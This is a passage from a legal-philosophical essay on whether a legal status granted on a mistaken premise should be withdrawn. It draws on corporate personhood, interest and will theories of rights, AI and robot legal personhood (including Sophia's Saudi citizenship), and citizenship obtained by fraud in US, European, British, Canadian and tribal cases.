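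Justice Hugo Black thought that the drafters' private intentions should not matter. Dissenting alone in 1938, he argued that "person" in the amendment did not include corporations, and that a secret purpose within the committee would not have changed this even if there had been one. On that reasoning, Conkling's story was never a good reason to give corporations rights, so exposing it was not by itself a reason to take those rights away, though Black had other reasons for wanting to do so.

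### Rights kept on another ground

The rights could survive the exposure of Conkling's story partly because their defenders had a different justification. In the lower court, Field had reasoned that a corporation consists of people, and that it would be strange if they lost the amendment's protection by joining one. If a state taxes a company unfairly, its shareholders bear the loss.

This idea was much older than the amendment. In 1805, Georgia taxed the Bank of the United States. The bank refused to pay, and a tax collector, Peter Deveaux, seized some of its silver. The bank wanted to sue him in federal court, which was open to disputes between citizens of different states. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall said that the bank was certainly not a citizen, but let it sue because its members were. Blair and Pollman (2015) argue in *The Derivative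 Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* that the Court has long derived corporate rights from the people who make up the corporation. Winkler adds that opponents of corporations often insisted that a company was a person in its own right, because a separate person could not claim its members' rights.

This justification is weakened by the fact that people form corporations largely to keep the company's affairs separate from their own. Shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts, so it seems too convenient to treat them as identical with it when it claims rights. The railroad's lawyer, John Norton Pomeroy, argued that taking a corporation's property meant taking its shareholders' property. But Harkins notes that Pomeroy had described the two as "entirely distinct" in an 1868 book. The counties argued that the state created corporations, gave them special privileges and could ask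 for something in return.

Field's defenders can reply that an unfair tax makes the shares worth less, whoever legally owns the fences. This is a reasonable answer about property, but it is less convincing about speech or religion, since the thousands of shareholders in a large company are unlikely to share one opinion for the company to express. If corporate rights rest on shareholders' interests, they should extend only as far as those interests do. For a long time the Court roughly followed this principle. The American Historical Association's *Property v. Liberty* explains that the Court usually protected the property of business corporations but not their liberty. In *Citizens United* (2010), however, the Court held that corporations have a right to spend money to influence elections.

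Long practice also helped the rights survive. Courts had been treating corporations as persons for fifty years by the time Graham published his findings, and finality would have been a reason to continue even if Field's argument had been poor. Harkins also concedes that most lawyers of the period would have taken "persons" to include corporations, whatever the drafters intended. So it is hard to tell whether the shareholder argument alone would have been enough to preserve the rights.

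Of the three accounts, the pragmatic one fits this history best, because judges gave corporations rights for the sake of other people and never because of anything a corporation felt or did. But this may limit what the history can show about other beings. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional persons, such as corporations, which the law creates, from natural persons, whom the law merely recognizes because of facts about their nature. A discovery about a corporation's nature could hardly show that it had never really been a person, since the law made it one, but such a discovery could show this about a being whose rights were supposed to rest on its nature.

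Alexander and colleagues also dispute the examples that Leibo and colleagues use. They argue that suing a ship is a way to reach its absent owners and does not make the ship a person, and that the legal person connected with a river is an organization of people who have rights and duties concerning it. If they are right, the survival of corporate rights supports keeping the family's program for the family's sake, but does not support the idea that anyone owes the program itself anything.

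### Manufacturing the appearance of status

If rights can rest on relationships, behavior or usefulness, someone can create rights by engineering these. A company could design companion robots that beg their owners not to switch them off, lobby for a law against switching them off, and keep collecting subscription fees. The customers' affection and the legal right would both be real even if the robots felt nothing.

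Leibo and colleagues warn of "dark patterns", designs that exploit people's social instincts, and they treat misplaced personhood as a problem to be managed. On their account, a community can refuse the robots a right that mainly serves the company and regulate the company instead. This policy is sensible, but it depends on who decides what is useful. Harkins calculates that a victory in *San Mateo* would have freed the railroad from the tax entirely, so the company had a strong reason to find corporate personhood useful. Slaveholders also found it useful to deny legal personhood to the people they enslaved. A pragmatist can condemn slavery but would have difficulty saying that the slaveholders were wrong about what those people were.

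Danaher can answer that a robot that only begs is far from equivalent to a person. To be equivalent, it would have to behave like a person in many situations over a long time, and a company that built such a robot might well have made something that mattered morally. Parents also create beings with rights, and nobody thinks those rights matter less because of it. Danaher concluded that people should think carefully before building such machines, because they would owe the machines something afterward. This reply is strong against crude tricks but weaker if companies find it much cheaper to copy the outward signs of a mind than to make one, because a good copy could then pass Danaher's test even if there were no one to protect.

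Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can point out that powerful people have manipulated tests based on properties too. The people whom Aristotle judged incapable of deliberation had no say in the test. But Aristotle's judgment was also false, and that is a large part of what was wrong with it. To argue that it was false, a critic of slavery has to appeal to what enslaved people were like, not only to how their masters lived with them.

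## Whether the holder has anything to lose

The adopted man in *Re B* wanted to give up his status and Roberto Moncada wanted to keep his, but both had a lot at stake, because a court's decision could affect their families, their plans and their sense of who they were. Fish that feel nothing, or a program trained on a dead woman's diaries, may have nothing at stake. The four views first disagree here, because some of their reasons for keeping a mistaken status concern the holder and others concern everybody else.

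### Interests and choices

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) asked what kinds of things can have rights. He thought it made no sense to say that a rock has rights, or that it lacks them because it is unworthy. Some people may have a duty to maintain the Taj Mahal, but they cannot help or hurt it. They look after it for the sake of national pride or of art lovers.

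Feinberg concluded that only beings that have interests, or can come to have them, can have rights. He argued that someone must be able to represent a rights holder, and a representative needs some interests to speak for. He also argued that a rights holder must be able to benefit, and nothing is good or bad for a being without interests.

He also separated duties *to* a thing from duties *regarding* it. A ban on picking wildflowers in a national park creates duties regarding the flowers, but people owe those duties to other people. So if a protected creature turned out to have no interests, the law could still protect it, but breaking the law would not wrong the creature.

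Feinberg thought that interests are made out of desires and aims, which require something like beliefs. On his view, a tree has no interests, because it needs water only in the way that a car needs oil. DeGrazia and Millum tie interests to sentience instead. If a machine had goals and something like beliefs but felt nothing, they would say it has no interests, while Feinberg's account leaves some room to say that it does. A holder with neither feelings nor aims most clearly has nothing to lose.

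Brownlee uses Joseph Raz's interest theory, on which a strong enough interest gives a being a right only if the being is capable of having rights. Raz thought that, apart from artificial persons such as corporations, only beings whose well-being has ultimate value can have rights. A being's well-being has ultimate value if it matters in itself and not just for what it contributes to someone else. Kurki notes that Raz denied that animals meet this condition, while another interest theorist, Matthew Kramer, thinks animals can have rights.

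The main rival to the interest theory is the will theory, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended. On this theory, having a right means controlling somebody else's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right because he can demand the money or cancel the debt. An interest theorist would say he has it because being repaid is good for him. The will theory does not easily account for the rights of newborn babies, who cannot make such choices but have legal rights that adults enforce for them.

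Unlike a baby, a machine that feels nothing might have rights on the will theory if it can decide whether to collect a debt. Learning that it has no feelings would not change that, but this does not show that taking away that power would hurt the machine. A will theorist could reply that overriding someone's choices can be disrespectful even when it does no harm. That is convincing about people, who care about running their own lives, but it is hard to see how overriding a machine that cares about nothing would be disrespectful.

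### How law can protect a thing without interests

Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a legislature passing a Robot Welfare Act, which bans certain acts of cruelty to household robots because people think the robots feel pain. On the interest theory, he says, the ban gives the robots rights if they have ultimate value. It seems to follow that if they lack ultimate value, they never had these rights, and discovering the mistake would not take any away. The Act would still be valid, and a court could still punish people for breaking it, but it would create only duties regarding robots.

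Many lawyers would disagree. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, for example, argue that an AI system becomes a legal person as soon as a legislature, court or head of state decides it is one. Kurki calls this the "Anything-Goes View". He replies that nobody could make sense of a law giving legal personhood to a sip of coffee he took one afternoon in June 2022. If there are limits, people have to argue about where they are, and a legislature cannot settle that by passing a statute. He accepts that lawmakers can treat a thing *as if* it were a person. The law may likewise treat a buyer who fails to return goods in time as having accepted them, whatever the buyer thought.

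Whether the robots had rights or people merely had duties regarding them makes little difference to the decision about withdrawal. In either case, the legislature must decide whether to keep the ban, and the robots have no stake in that decision.

Kurki does allow one way for a thing without interests to have claims against others. In Kurki's example, people set up a foundation to preserve an old manuscript, and a single AI system does all its work. The system doesn't care about the manuscript, but it can hold claims as the foundation's administrator because people thought the manuscript was worth preserving. If the foundation's rules replaced the system every five years, the old one would lose its claims along with the job, but it wouldn't be any worse off. But if the claims disappeared altogether, the people who wanted to save the manuscript would have a reason to complain.

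In another of Kurki's examples, an AI system controls a company that no longer has any owners. A programming error causes it to start pursuing a purpose that harms its creator and everyone else. Kurki thinks it would still be a legal person as long as courts enforced its contracts, since the other parties' duties have to be owed to someone. But he thinks the legal system would probably be making a moral error by protecting it. This seems right, because the AI's claims were justified only by a human project that it no longer serves.

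### Harm and expectations

The most obvious reason to leave a mistaken status in place is that removing it would harm the holder. This reason doesn't apply if the holder has no interests. Unlike the Grand Ronde members, a robot that feels and wants nothing would not be harmed by losing its status.

The holder's expectations no longer matter either. Brownlee thinks expectations matter because people build their lives around them. A machine with no interests might predict that its legal status will continue and adjust its behavior accordingly, but it loses nothing if the prediction is wrong. The people who own or use the machine may also have expectations, which the state might have to respect for their sake.

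Beings that used to have interests are an exception. Feinberg argued that some of a person's interests, such as an interest in what happens to their property, survive death, and that we can owe it to the dead to respect those interests. He thought that permanently unconscious patients no longer have interests or rights, but that instructions they left earlier could still have a claim on us. He added that there might be "a dozen other reasons" to treat such patients as if they had rights.

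So it matters whether the holder lost its interests or never had any. The family's program may never have had interests, but the matriarch did. If she had asked her children to keep it running, deleting it might wrong her. That would be a reason to keep the program, but it would not make the program a rights holder.

### Other people's stake in the status

The reason to protect people who dealt with the holder does not depend on whether the holder has interests. Ulpian's concern for the people who had brought cases before Barbarius, the runaway slave who became praetor, would apply equally if Barbarius had been a machine. His suggestion that the Romans would have freed Barbarius does not carry over in the same way, because freedom does not benefit something without interests.

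The same applies to a company run by an AI system. If a court declared that the company had never existed, its suppliers might have nobody to sue for unpaid bills. This is a good reason to honor the company's old contracts but not to let it sign new ones, so it doesn't justify keeping the status.

Public confidence in the law is a more complicated reason to keep a mistaken status. Feinberg observed that nobody would bother with wills or life insurance if promises stopped binding when the person they were made to died. Wills are therefore honored for the sake of the living, which even someone who doubts that the dead have interests can accept. Similarly, a state might let a robot keep a status granted by mistake so that people can go on trusting official decisions.

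But people who make wills know they will die, whereas nobody expects to turn out to be a robot. When the government revoked Moncada's passport, other Americans born to foreign officials had reason to wonder about their own. They would have much less reason to worry if it revoked a robot's passport. They might still worry if officials used a test that could wrongly classify people as having no interests, or if the state had encouraged people to invest money relying on the robot's status. In both cases, people's confidence in how the state treats them is worth protecting.

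### Indirect duties

Kant thought that we have no duties to animals but should not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals makes people more callous toward each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls theories like this "indirect". They allow us to protect a being without moral status for the sake of human morality, so they could support protecting a robot that feels nothing.

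Feinberg described two versions of this idea in law. In the nineteenth century, people often said that laws against cruelty to animals were meant to prevent cruel habits that might later endanger humans. In 1963, the law professor Louis Schwartz argued that these laws protect the feelings of people who identify with a tortured dog or horse. Feinberg thought this explanation was artificial, because it would be hard to explain why people have such feelings unless they believed that the animals deserved protection for their own sake.

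Feinberg's objection suggests that Schwartz's reason might no longer hold once people discover a mistake. If the mistreatment of a robot upsets people because they think it suffers, many of them should be less upset once they learn that it doesn't. Some would probably still find the mistreatment hard to watch. Their distress would count for something, but it would be a fairly weak reason to restrict what other people do with their own machines.

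Kant's reason depends on whether abusing something lifelike makes people more likely to abuse those who can suffer, not on what onlookers believe. That is a question for psychologists, and the answer may be different for a robot that screams than for one that looks like a vacuum cleaner. If there is such an effect, it would justify a ban on cruelty to the robot, but not letting it own property or vote, since denying a machine those rights doesn't make people callous.

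The effect on how we treat other beings could also be a reason to withdraw rights. If the state insisted on the rights of machines that everyone knew felt nothing, people might take rights less seriously, including those of animals and humans.

Sometimes a right is granted entirely for its effect on other people. Christopher Stone argued in 1972 that trees and rivers should have legal rights. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes his hope that this would "contribute to a change in popular consciousness" and describes it as a first step toward changing how a community sees the environment. Learning that a river has no interests would not undermine this reason, which depends instead on people continuing to find the gesture meaningful.

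### Sophia's citizenship

On October 25, 2017, a Saudi government communications office announced on Twitter that the country had granted citizenship to a robot, according to CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* (2017). Sophia, a talking humanoid made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, was appearing at an investment conference in Riyadh that promoted the kingdom's economic plans. The robot told the audience it was "very honored and proud". The World Economic Forum's *A robot has just been granted citizenship of Saudi Arabia* (2017) notes that the robot gave no details of what the citizenship involved.

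The grant seems to have given Sophia no identifiable legal right. Kurki finds its legal effects "extremely unclear", if there were any, and concludes that the announcement was a marketing stunt. He quotes the journalist Robert David Hart, who presumed that Hanson Robotics neither paid Sophia nor asked for its consent before modifying it. Hart also wondered what would happen if Sophia committed a crime, wanted to get married or applied for asylum. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) also treats the grant as publicity and describes Sophia as essentially a sophisticated chatbot with a silicone face.

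Sophia is a good example of a holder with nothing to lose. If Saudi Arabia withdrew the robot's citizenship, Hanson Robotics might lose some publicity, and the officials who announced the grant might be embarrassed. There is no sign that anyone signed a contract, lent money or made plans because Sophia was a citizen, so almost none of the reasons for keeping a mistaken status apply. Sophia is not a good example of a mistaken premise, though, because the grant does not appear to have depended on a belief that the robot could feel anything.

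The people with the best reason to complain were those who felt insulted by the grant. The South China Morning Post reported an outcry against Saudi Arabia, which was accused of treating women as second-class citizens. The International Business Times quoted a journalist who complained that the robot had become a citizen before migrant workers who had lived there their whole lives. They could not leave the country without their employer's consent.

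Withdrawing Sophia's citizenship would not have given any of these workers a passport, so the leveling-down objection applies here too. But withdrawal would have removed the insult without making the robot worse off. The case for withdrawal is therefore mainly symbolic, though it seems stronger than the case for keeping a citizenship that protects nobody.

A Virginia law had more practical effect. It gives delivery robots on a sidewalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", which Gunkel takes to mean that the robots really have rights. Kurki doubts this, pointing out that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. He adds that a driver who ran over a delivery robot would presumably have to compensate its owner, not the robot. If Virginia repealed the law, delivery companies and their customers could reasonably ask for time to adjust, but they would be asking for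 their own sake, not the robots'.

### When the holder matters less than people thought

The decision is harder when a being has interests, but fewer or simpler ones than people believed. One approach is to match each right to the interest that supports it. *Animal rights and animal experiments* uses Raz's theory to argue that animals have a right not to be killed or made to suffer in experiments, but no right against being used in them, because they, unlike most humans, have no fundamental interest in liberty. On this approach, a legislature that gave chimpanzees a right to liberty because it misunderstood their minds could end that right and still protect them from pain.

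Kurki's theory of legal personhood shows how a legal system could do this. He treats personhood as a bundle of separate legal positions. Some, such as protection from injury, the ability to own property and freedom from being owned, do not require the holder to do anything. Others, such as making contracts and being responsible for crimes, require the ability to reason about law. Adults usually have both kinds, while infants have only the first.

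If a being turned out to suffer like a person but understand much less, the state could treat it more like an infant. A guardian would make its contracts, but its protection from injury would not need to shrink, because it could still suffer. It might even be better off, because the state would no longer prosecute it for acts it could not understand.

A general rule that rights should shrink with abilities would be much more dangerous. In *The Concept of Moral Person*, Nino points out that people differ in intelligence and in their capacity to choose. If rights depended on the degree of these capacities, cleverer people would have more rights. Nino finds this "elitist outlook" even more shocking than basing rights on membership in the human species.

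His solution is that basic moral principles apply to everyone and everything, but only some beings can enjoy the rights that follow. He says he has a right to speak Chinese even though he doesn't know how. Similarly, nobody would need to take the right to free speech away from an animal wrongly thought to have language, because the animal could never use it.

Leaving an unused right in place is an attractive way to avoid officially downgrading anyone, but it works only when the right doesn't burden other people. If a guardian can enforce a chimpanzee's legal right to liberty, the zoo has to open the cage whether or not the chimpanzee values freedom, so somebody would still have to decide whether the right should continue.

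Matching rights to interests avoids most of Nino's worry, because a being's rights then depend on whether it has a certain interest, not on how intelligent it is. Two people who can both suffer have the same claim to protection from pain, however different their abilities. But part of the problem remains, as the words "unlike most humans" imply. Some people with severe cognitive impairments may have no more interest in liberty than a chimpanzee does, and few of us would accept taking away their right to it. Treating them differently from chimpanzees requires another reason, such as their relationships with other people or the danger of giving officials the power to judge who has an interest in liberty.

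Correcting the mistake can also harm a being that has some interests. Suppose a court moves an elephant from a zoo to a sanctuary because it believes that elephants value liberty. Ten years later, researchers show that they do not, but by then the elephant has grown attached to its herd and would be miserable without it. The court could end the elephant's right to liberty and still have good reason to leave it in the sanctuary.

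## Whether it matters who deceived whom

Unlike the elephant in the sanctuary, which had no part in the mistake about its mind, some people got their status by lying to the officials who granted it. They may lose as much as an innocent holder would if that status is taken back, so anyone who wants to treat them worse needs a reason other than the size of the loss.

### Four kinds of deceiver

A woman who hides a criminal conviction when she applies for citizenship deceives the state for her own benefit. A father who lies about where his daughter was born deceives it for his daughter's benefit, and she may be too young to know. Similarly, in *Re J*, an adult deceived an English court into making an adoption order, but the order also changed a child's legal status. Roscoe Conkling told his false story about the Fourteenth Amendment on behalf of a railroad, though a company is responsible for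 a lawyer it hires in a way that a child is not responsible for her father.

The deceiver may also be an outsider who profits. Suppose a company that makes plant-based fish sticks fakes the experiments that persuade a legislature to grant fish a right not to be caught. The resulting ban on fishing brings the company more customers.

Officials can lie too. A clerk might take a fee for himself, tell an immigrant that she qualifies for citizenship when he knows she does not, and give her a genuine certificate. The state then has a weak complaint against her, because its own employee deceived her. Its complaint would be much stronger if she had bribed him.

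### What the maxims are for

Lawyers have two old maxims about fraud. One is that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a 16-year-old in New York had poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let the boy inherit.

The other maxim is that "fraud unravels everything." Lord Denning, an English judge, used those words in a 1956 case in which a tenant accused his landlords of raising the rent with a false declaration about repairs. Denning did not always take benefits away from innocent people, though the maxim's wording seems to include them. In *Lewis v. Averay* (1971), a con man posing as a well-known actor bought a car with a worthless check and sold it to a student. Denning and his colleagues let the student keep the car. The original seller could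 have canceled the sale while the con man still had the car, but not after an innocent person had paid for it.

People justify these maxims in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions about who should lose what. One is deterrence. If liars kept their citizenship after getting caught, other applicants would have less reason to tell the truth. But taking the citizenship back only returns liars to where they started, so it may not deter anyone who had little to lose. Taking citizenship from a liar's children might deter parents more, but it would hurt children in order to influence adults.

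Another reason is desert, the idea that liars should lose what they gained because they behaved badly. It applies only to the guilty, and it requires the loss to fit the wrong. Few people would think that someone deserves to lose their nationality for hiding a speeding ticket.

The last reason is defective consent. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about the risks has not really agreed to it, and arguably neither has a state that grants citizenship because of a lie. This reason applies whoever told the lie, so it can count against an innocent child. Because it also applies to honest mistakes, it cannot explain why deceit is worse. If the state would have granted citizenship anyway, the lie has not made its consent defective.

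### Lies that made a difference

American courts have mostly asked whether the lie hid a reason to refuse citizenship. The Germans captured Feodor Fedorenko, a Soviet soldier, in 1941 and made him an armed guard at the Treblinka death camp. When he applied for an American visa in 1949, he said he had been a farmer in Poland and then a forced laborer in a German factory. He did factory work in Connecticut for nearly three decades and became a citizen in 1970.

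The government sued in 1977 to revoke his citizenship. Six survivors of Treblinka testified that they had seen him attack prisoners. The trial judge found that the Germans had forced him to serve and that the government had not proved he committed atrocities. The judge let him remain a citizen, partly because he had lived responsibly in the United States.

An appeals court reversed this decision, and Justice Marshall agreed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fedorenko v. United States* (1981) that Fedorenko had to lose his citizenship. The law on refugee visas excluded anyone who had helped the enemy persecute civilians, willingly or not. Fedorenko's visa was therefore invalid, and he could not qualify for citizenship without a valid one. Marshall added that once the government has proved its case, a judge cannot excuse the person, however well they have lived since.

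The lie in *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, was less serious. Juozas Kungys had given a false date and place of birth when he became a citizen in 1954. The government also accused him of helping to kill more than 2,000 Lithuanian civilians, most of them Jewish, but the trial judge found the evidence insufficient. Kungys said he had first changed his birth details during the war so that he could get identity papers from the Nazis and seem too old for conscription.

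The justices held that a lie counts only if it had a natural tendency to influence the officials' decision. Justice Scalia thought the government had not shown that Kungys's false birth details had this tendency. In a part of his opinion that only two colleagues joined, he proposed that courts presume that anyone who told such a lie was unqualified for citizenship. Under his proposal, the person could keep their citizenship by proving that they had met the requirement the lie concerned.

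Divna Maslenjak, an ethnic Serb from Bosnia, told American officials in 1998 that her family needed refuge, partly because Serbs would mistreat them over her husband's refusal to serve in the Bosnian Serb army. In fact he had been an officer in a brigade of that army that took part in the massacre of some 8,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. When she applied for citizenship, she swore that she had never lied to immigration officials. She later admitted the truth while trying to prevent her husband's deportation. The government prosecuted her for obtaining citizenship illegally, and anyone convicted of this crime automatically loses that citizenship. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict her even if her lie had not influenced the decision to grant her citizenship.

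In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), Justice Kagan held for the U.S. Supreme Court that a person obtains citizenship illegally only if an illegal act contributed to the grant. She imagined an applicant who fills out the forms in a government office with a knife in her handbag. The applicant has broken the law against weapons in federal buildings, but Kagan wrote that nobody would say she obtained her citizenship illegally.

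When the illegal act is a lie, jurors have to consider what a reasonable official who knew the truth and applied the law properly would have done. If the hidden fact was itself disqualifying, such as a conviction for a serious felony, the lie must have contributed. If it was not, the government has to show that the truth would have led reasonable officials to investigate further and that the investigation "would predictably have disclosed" some disqualifying fact. It does not have to prove that the investigation would certainly have succeeded, because witnesses disappear over the years and Kagan thought the liar should bear the uncertainty that the lie created. But an applicant who proves that she was qualified all along has a complete defense.

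The justices sent the case back because the jury had not considered any of this. The Insightful Immigration Blog points out that Kagan's test is harder for the government to meet than the one in *Kungys*, which applies when the government sues in civil court instead of prosecuting.

Kagan also worried about how secure new citizens' status would be. The application form asks about every group the applicant has ever belonged to and every offense they have ever committed, even if they were never arrested for it. If any false answer were enough to revoke citizenship, a prosecutor could take it from someone many years later because she had been too embarrassed to mention an online support group.

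Her test is easiest to defend as a version of defective consent. On a theory of desert, a lie under oath would count against the applicant whether or not it made a difference. But the state can fine or imprison the applicant for lying without revoking citizenship. The test also gives a sensible answer when parents bribe a witness to say that their child was born in the country. If the child really was born there, the child keeps citizenship, because the bribe obtained only what the child already had a claim to, and the state can punish the parents.

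The complete defense weakens deterrence a little, because an applicant who is unsure whether she qualifies might hide the doubtful fact and argue about it only if someone finds out. Resolving the uncertainty against an applicant who lied makes hiding the fact less advantageous.

### Weighing the deceit against the loss

European judges have given more weight to what the liar would lose. Janko Rottmann, an Austrian, moved to Munich in 1995 after a court in Graz had questioned him about suspected fraud, which he denied. He didn't mention the investigation when he applied for German nationality. He became German in February 1999 and lost his Austrian nationality as a result. That summer, Austrian officials told officials in Munich that there was a warrant for his arrest. In July 2000 Bavaria withdrew his naturalization retroactively, although this would leave him stateless.

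In *Janko Rottmann v Freistaat Bayern* (2010), the European Court of Justice accepted that a state may withdraw citizenship obtained by deception. The judges thought a state could legitimately protect the "solidarity and good faith" between itself and its nationals. They also noted that treaties that generally forbid states to make people stateless contain an exception for fraud.

But the judges required German courts to check that the withdrawal was proportionate. The courts had to consider its effects on Rottmann and, if relevant, his family, including the loss of the rights of EU citizenship. They also had to consider how serious his offense was, how much time had passed, and whether he could regain Austrian citizenship. Germany did not have to wait until he regained it, but it might have to give him a reasonable time to try.

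This seems better than the rule in *Fedorenko*, at least if part of the reason for revoking citizenship is that the liar deserves it. Losing every nationality is a severe penalty for concealing an accusation, and a judge should be able to say so. Weighing elapsed time rewards people who hide the truth successfully, but a court could reduce that reward by giving more weight to the years after officials learned the truth. Time would not have helped Rottmann much either way, since Bavaria acted only seventeen months after he became German.

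Bavaria had a more detailed rule about fault for cash payments and similar benefits. Officials could not take back a benefit granted unlawfully if the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserved protection. Recipients could not claim this protection if they had used fraud, threats or bribery, if they knew the grant was unlawful or were seriously negligent in not knowing, or if they had obtained the benefit by giving information that was false or incomplete in an important respect. Read literally, the last exception covers someone who made an honest mistake on a form, so it depends on who caused the error and not only on who was to blame.

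The European Convention on Nationality is closer to a rule about fault. It lets states take away a nationality obtained through fraud, false information or concealment "attributable to the applicant". When a parent filled out the form, the applicant may be a child, and it could be argued either way whether the parent's deception is attributable to that child.

### Grants that are void and grants that the state can withdraw

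British officials could once avoid such questions by declaring a grant of citizenship void. Dinjan Hysaj, an Albanian, arrived in 1998 and claimed asylum under his real name, but pretended to be a child from Kosovo who had suffered persecution there. He became British in 2004. Agron Bakijasi, another Albanian, lied about his name as well and became British in 2006. When officials discovered the lies, the Home Secretary decided that neither man had ever been British, instead of using her power to deprive them of citizenship.

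If a grant of nationality is void, it never had any legal effect. The state has nothing to withdraw, and children who got their nationality through the holder may never have had it either. If the grant is valid but can be withdrawn, the holder keeps the nationality until the state withdraws it. In Britain the holder can then usually appeal to a tribunal, and the loss is not retroactive.

In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Hysaj and others) v Secretary of State* (2017), Lady Hale explained how judges had gradually come to treat more grants of citizenship as void. In a 1978 case, a man had registered as a citizen by impersonating his dead brother-in-law. The judges reasoned that nobody had become a citizen, because the dead man could not become one, and officials had never considered the impostor. Later judges applied this reasoning to someone whose supposed father had registered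 him as a son, and to the wife and four children of a man who had entered Britain under another man's name.

But the judges took a different view of a woman who had applied under her real name as the wife of a British citizen. Her husband turned out to have obtained his British passport under a false identity. They refused to say that she had never been a citizen, because doing so could cause uncertainty and injustice, including for any children. It is hard to see why she should keep her citizenship when, in another case, children lose theirs because of a parent's lie.

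By the time Hysaj's case reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with him. Khan (2018), in *Case Comment*, finds it extraordinary that the Home Office asked the judges to rule for Hysaj and Bakijasi, who had both deceived it, and adds that officials took no concrete action when Hysaj's lies first came to light. Lady Hale accepted the government's new position. A grant is void if one real person impersonates another who qualifies for citizenship, but these men had invented details about themselves, so officials had really made them citizens and could still deprive them of citizenship by the ordinary procedure. The government also accepted that the men's four children were British.

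Treating the grants as void came close to applying Denning's maxim literally, and some of the people it hurt most had told no lies. Under the new approach, the state can take citizenship from a liar without taking it from the liar's family. The remaining exception is defensible, since an official who approves one man's application has not agreed to give anything to another man using his name. But this reason also concerns consent, and it does little to settle what the state should do once the impostor has children.

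### José and his friend's passport

De Groot and Wautelet (2014), in *Quasi-loss of nationality*, describe a case that is harder to judge. José fled Chile in 1977, during Pinochet's dictatorship, on a friend's passport. He applied for refugee status in the Netherlands under the friend's name and kept using it. He married an American, had two children and became Dutch in 1986. By 2014 he wanted his own name back. But Dutch law treated a naturalization obtained through identity fraud before April 2003 as void from the start. If José told the truth, the law would treat him as never having been Dutch, and his children would lose their nationality too.

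José does not seem to deserve this. People often cannot ask the government they are fleeing for a passport, and the 1951 Refugee Convention limits states' power to punish refugees for entering illegally. It is harder to excuse him for continuing to use the name once he was safe, though admitting the truth might have put his refuge at risk.

Whether the Dutch state really consented depends on why it let José stay. If José was in danger, officials would probably have accepted him under his own name, and on Kagan's reasoning he would have a good defense. If the friend was in danger instead, officials protected José because of the false name, and the case looks more like Maslenjak's.

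A British court would probably treat José's naturalization as valid until the state withdrew it. His friend was a real person, as in the 1978 case, but José himself had lived in the country and met the requirements there.

Deterrence is a weak argument for the Dutch rule in a case like this. José's secret was safe as long as he kept lying, and the rule would penalize him for correcting the record. Anyone in his position who knew about the rule would have a strong reason to keep the false name for life. Irena and Julio were about thirty by then, had been born in the Netherlands and had deceived nobody. Even someone who thinks José should lose his nationality can say they should keep theirs.

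### The spies' son

Alexander Vavilov was as innocent as José's children. When he was born in Toronto in 1994, his parents were secretly working for Russian intelligence, and he learned this only when the United States arrested them in 2010. He later took a DNA test and changed his last name from Foley at the request of Canadian passport officials. Canada gave him a citizenship certificate in 2013 and canceled it the next year.

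Nearly everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the law excludes the children of foreign diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The official in charge decided that undercover spies were employees of this kind, and that Vavilov had therefore never been Canadian.

In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), all the judges of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Vavilov, but his innocence was not the reason. According to the court staff's summary, the exception to citizenship by birth covers only the children of people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, and his parents had none.

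Moncada lost his citizenship because his father, who had served openly as a diplomat, had immunity, while Vavilov kept his because his parents had worked in secret. An earlier judge in Vavilov's case had called it an "absurd result" to exclude the children of spies who work at an embassy but not the children of spies who enter the country illegally. The result is not absurd, because the exception is meant to exclude families whom the country's laws do not fully bind, not to punish spying. Canada could have put Vavilov's parents in prison.

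Their deceit also did not make him a citizen, since he would have been Canadian even if they had been open about being spies. The case therefore does not show that a child can keep a status that a parent's lie produced. If they had brought a baby from Russia and falsely registered a birth in Toronto, the child would have needed a different argument, such as one based on ties to Canada.

*Why the Vavilov children, the sons of Russian spies, are Canadians*, published in Maclean's, complains that Canada applied "the fathers' sins unequally". The government had tried four times to revoke the citizenship of a man named Oberlander, saying he had not been fully open about his wartime record, but it never questioned his Canadian-born children's status. The complaint is fair if the government was really objecting to the parents' dishonesty. If it honestly believed that the exception covered spies,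 it had a reason to treat the families differently, though a mistaken one.

### Clean hands at Grand Ronde

Innocence mattered much more in the Grand Ronde tribe's court of appeals. Rebecca Crocker applied to join the tribe in 1985 and stated on the form that she belonged to the Siletz Tribe. Grand Ronde's constitution barred members of other tribes unless they had given up that membership in writing. She had not, but Grand Ronde enrolled her in February 1986. In June she wrote to Siletz that she planned to remain a member there. Siletz removed her later that month for belonging to both tribes. Grand Ronde kept her on its roll until 2013, when it removed her after an audit.

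In *Crocker v. Tribal Council for the Confederated Tribes of the Grand Ronde* (2016), Crocker relied on estoppel and laches, the doctrines that protected the members in *Alexander*. Judge Patricia Paul of the Grand Ronde Tribal Court refused to apply them. Anyone who invokes them must have "clean hands", meaning that they have acted fairly in the matter at issue. Crocker had sought membership knowing that the tribe did not allow dual membership, and she kept challenging her removal even though the records contradicted her claim to have left Siletz. Miller, who wrote the decision in *Alexander*, agreed.

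The two rulings are consistent if the doctrines protect only people who did not know anything was wrong. In both cases the tribe took 27 years to act and could have found the problem in its own records. The requirement of clean hands gives a reason to protect only the innocent, because people should not ask a court to save them from the results of their own unfairness.

But Crocker may not have deceived anyone when she joined. She disclosed her Siletz membership on the form, and when she decided to keep it, she asked Siletz to tell Grand Ronde. She belonged to both tribes for less than four months and then only to Grand Ronde for the next 27 years, so removing her presumably left her with no tribe.

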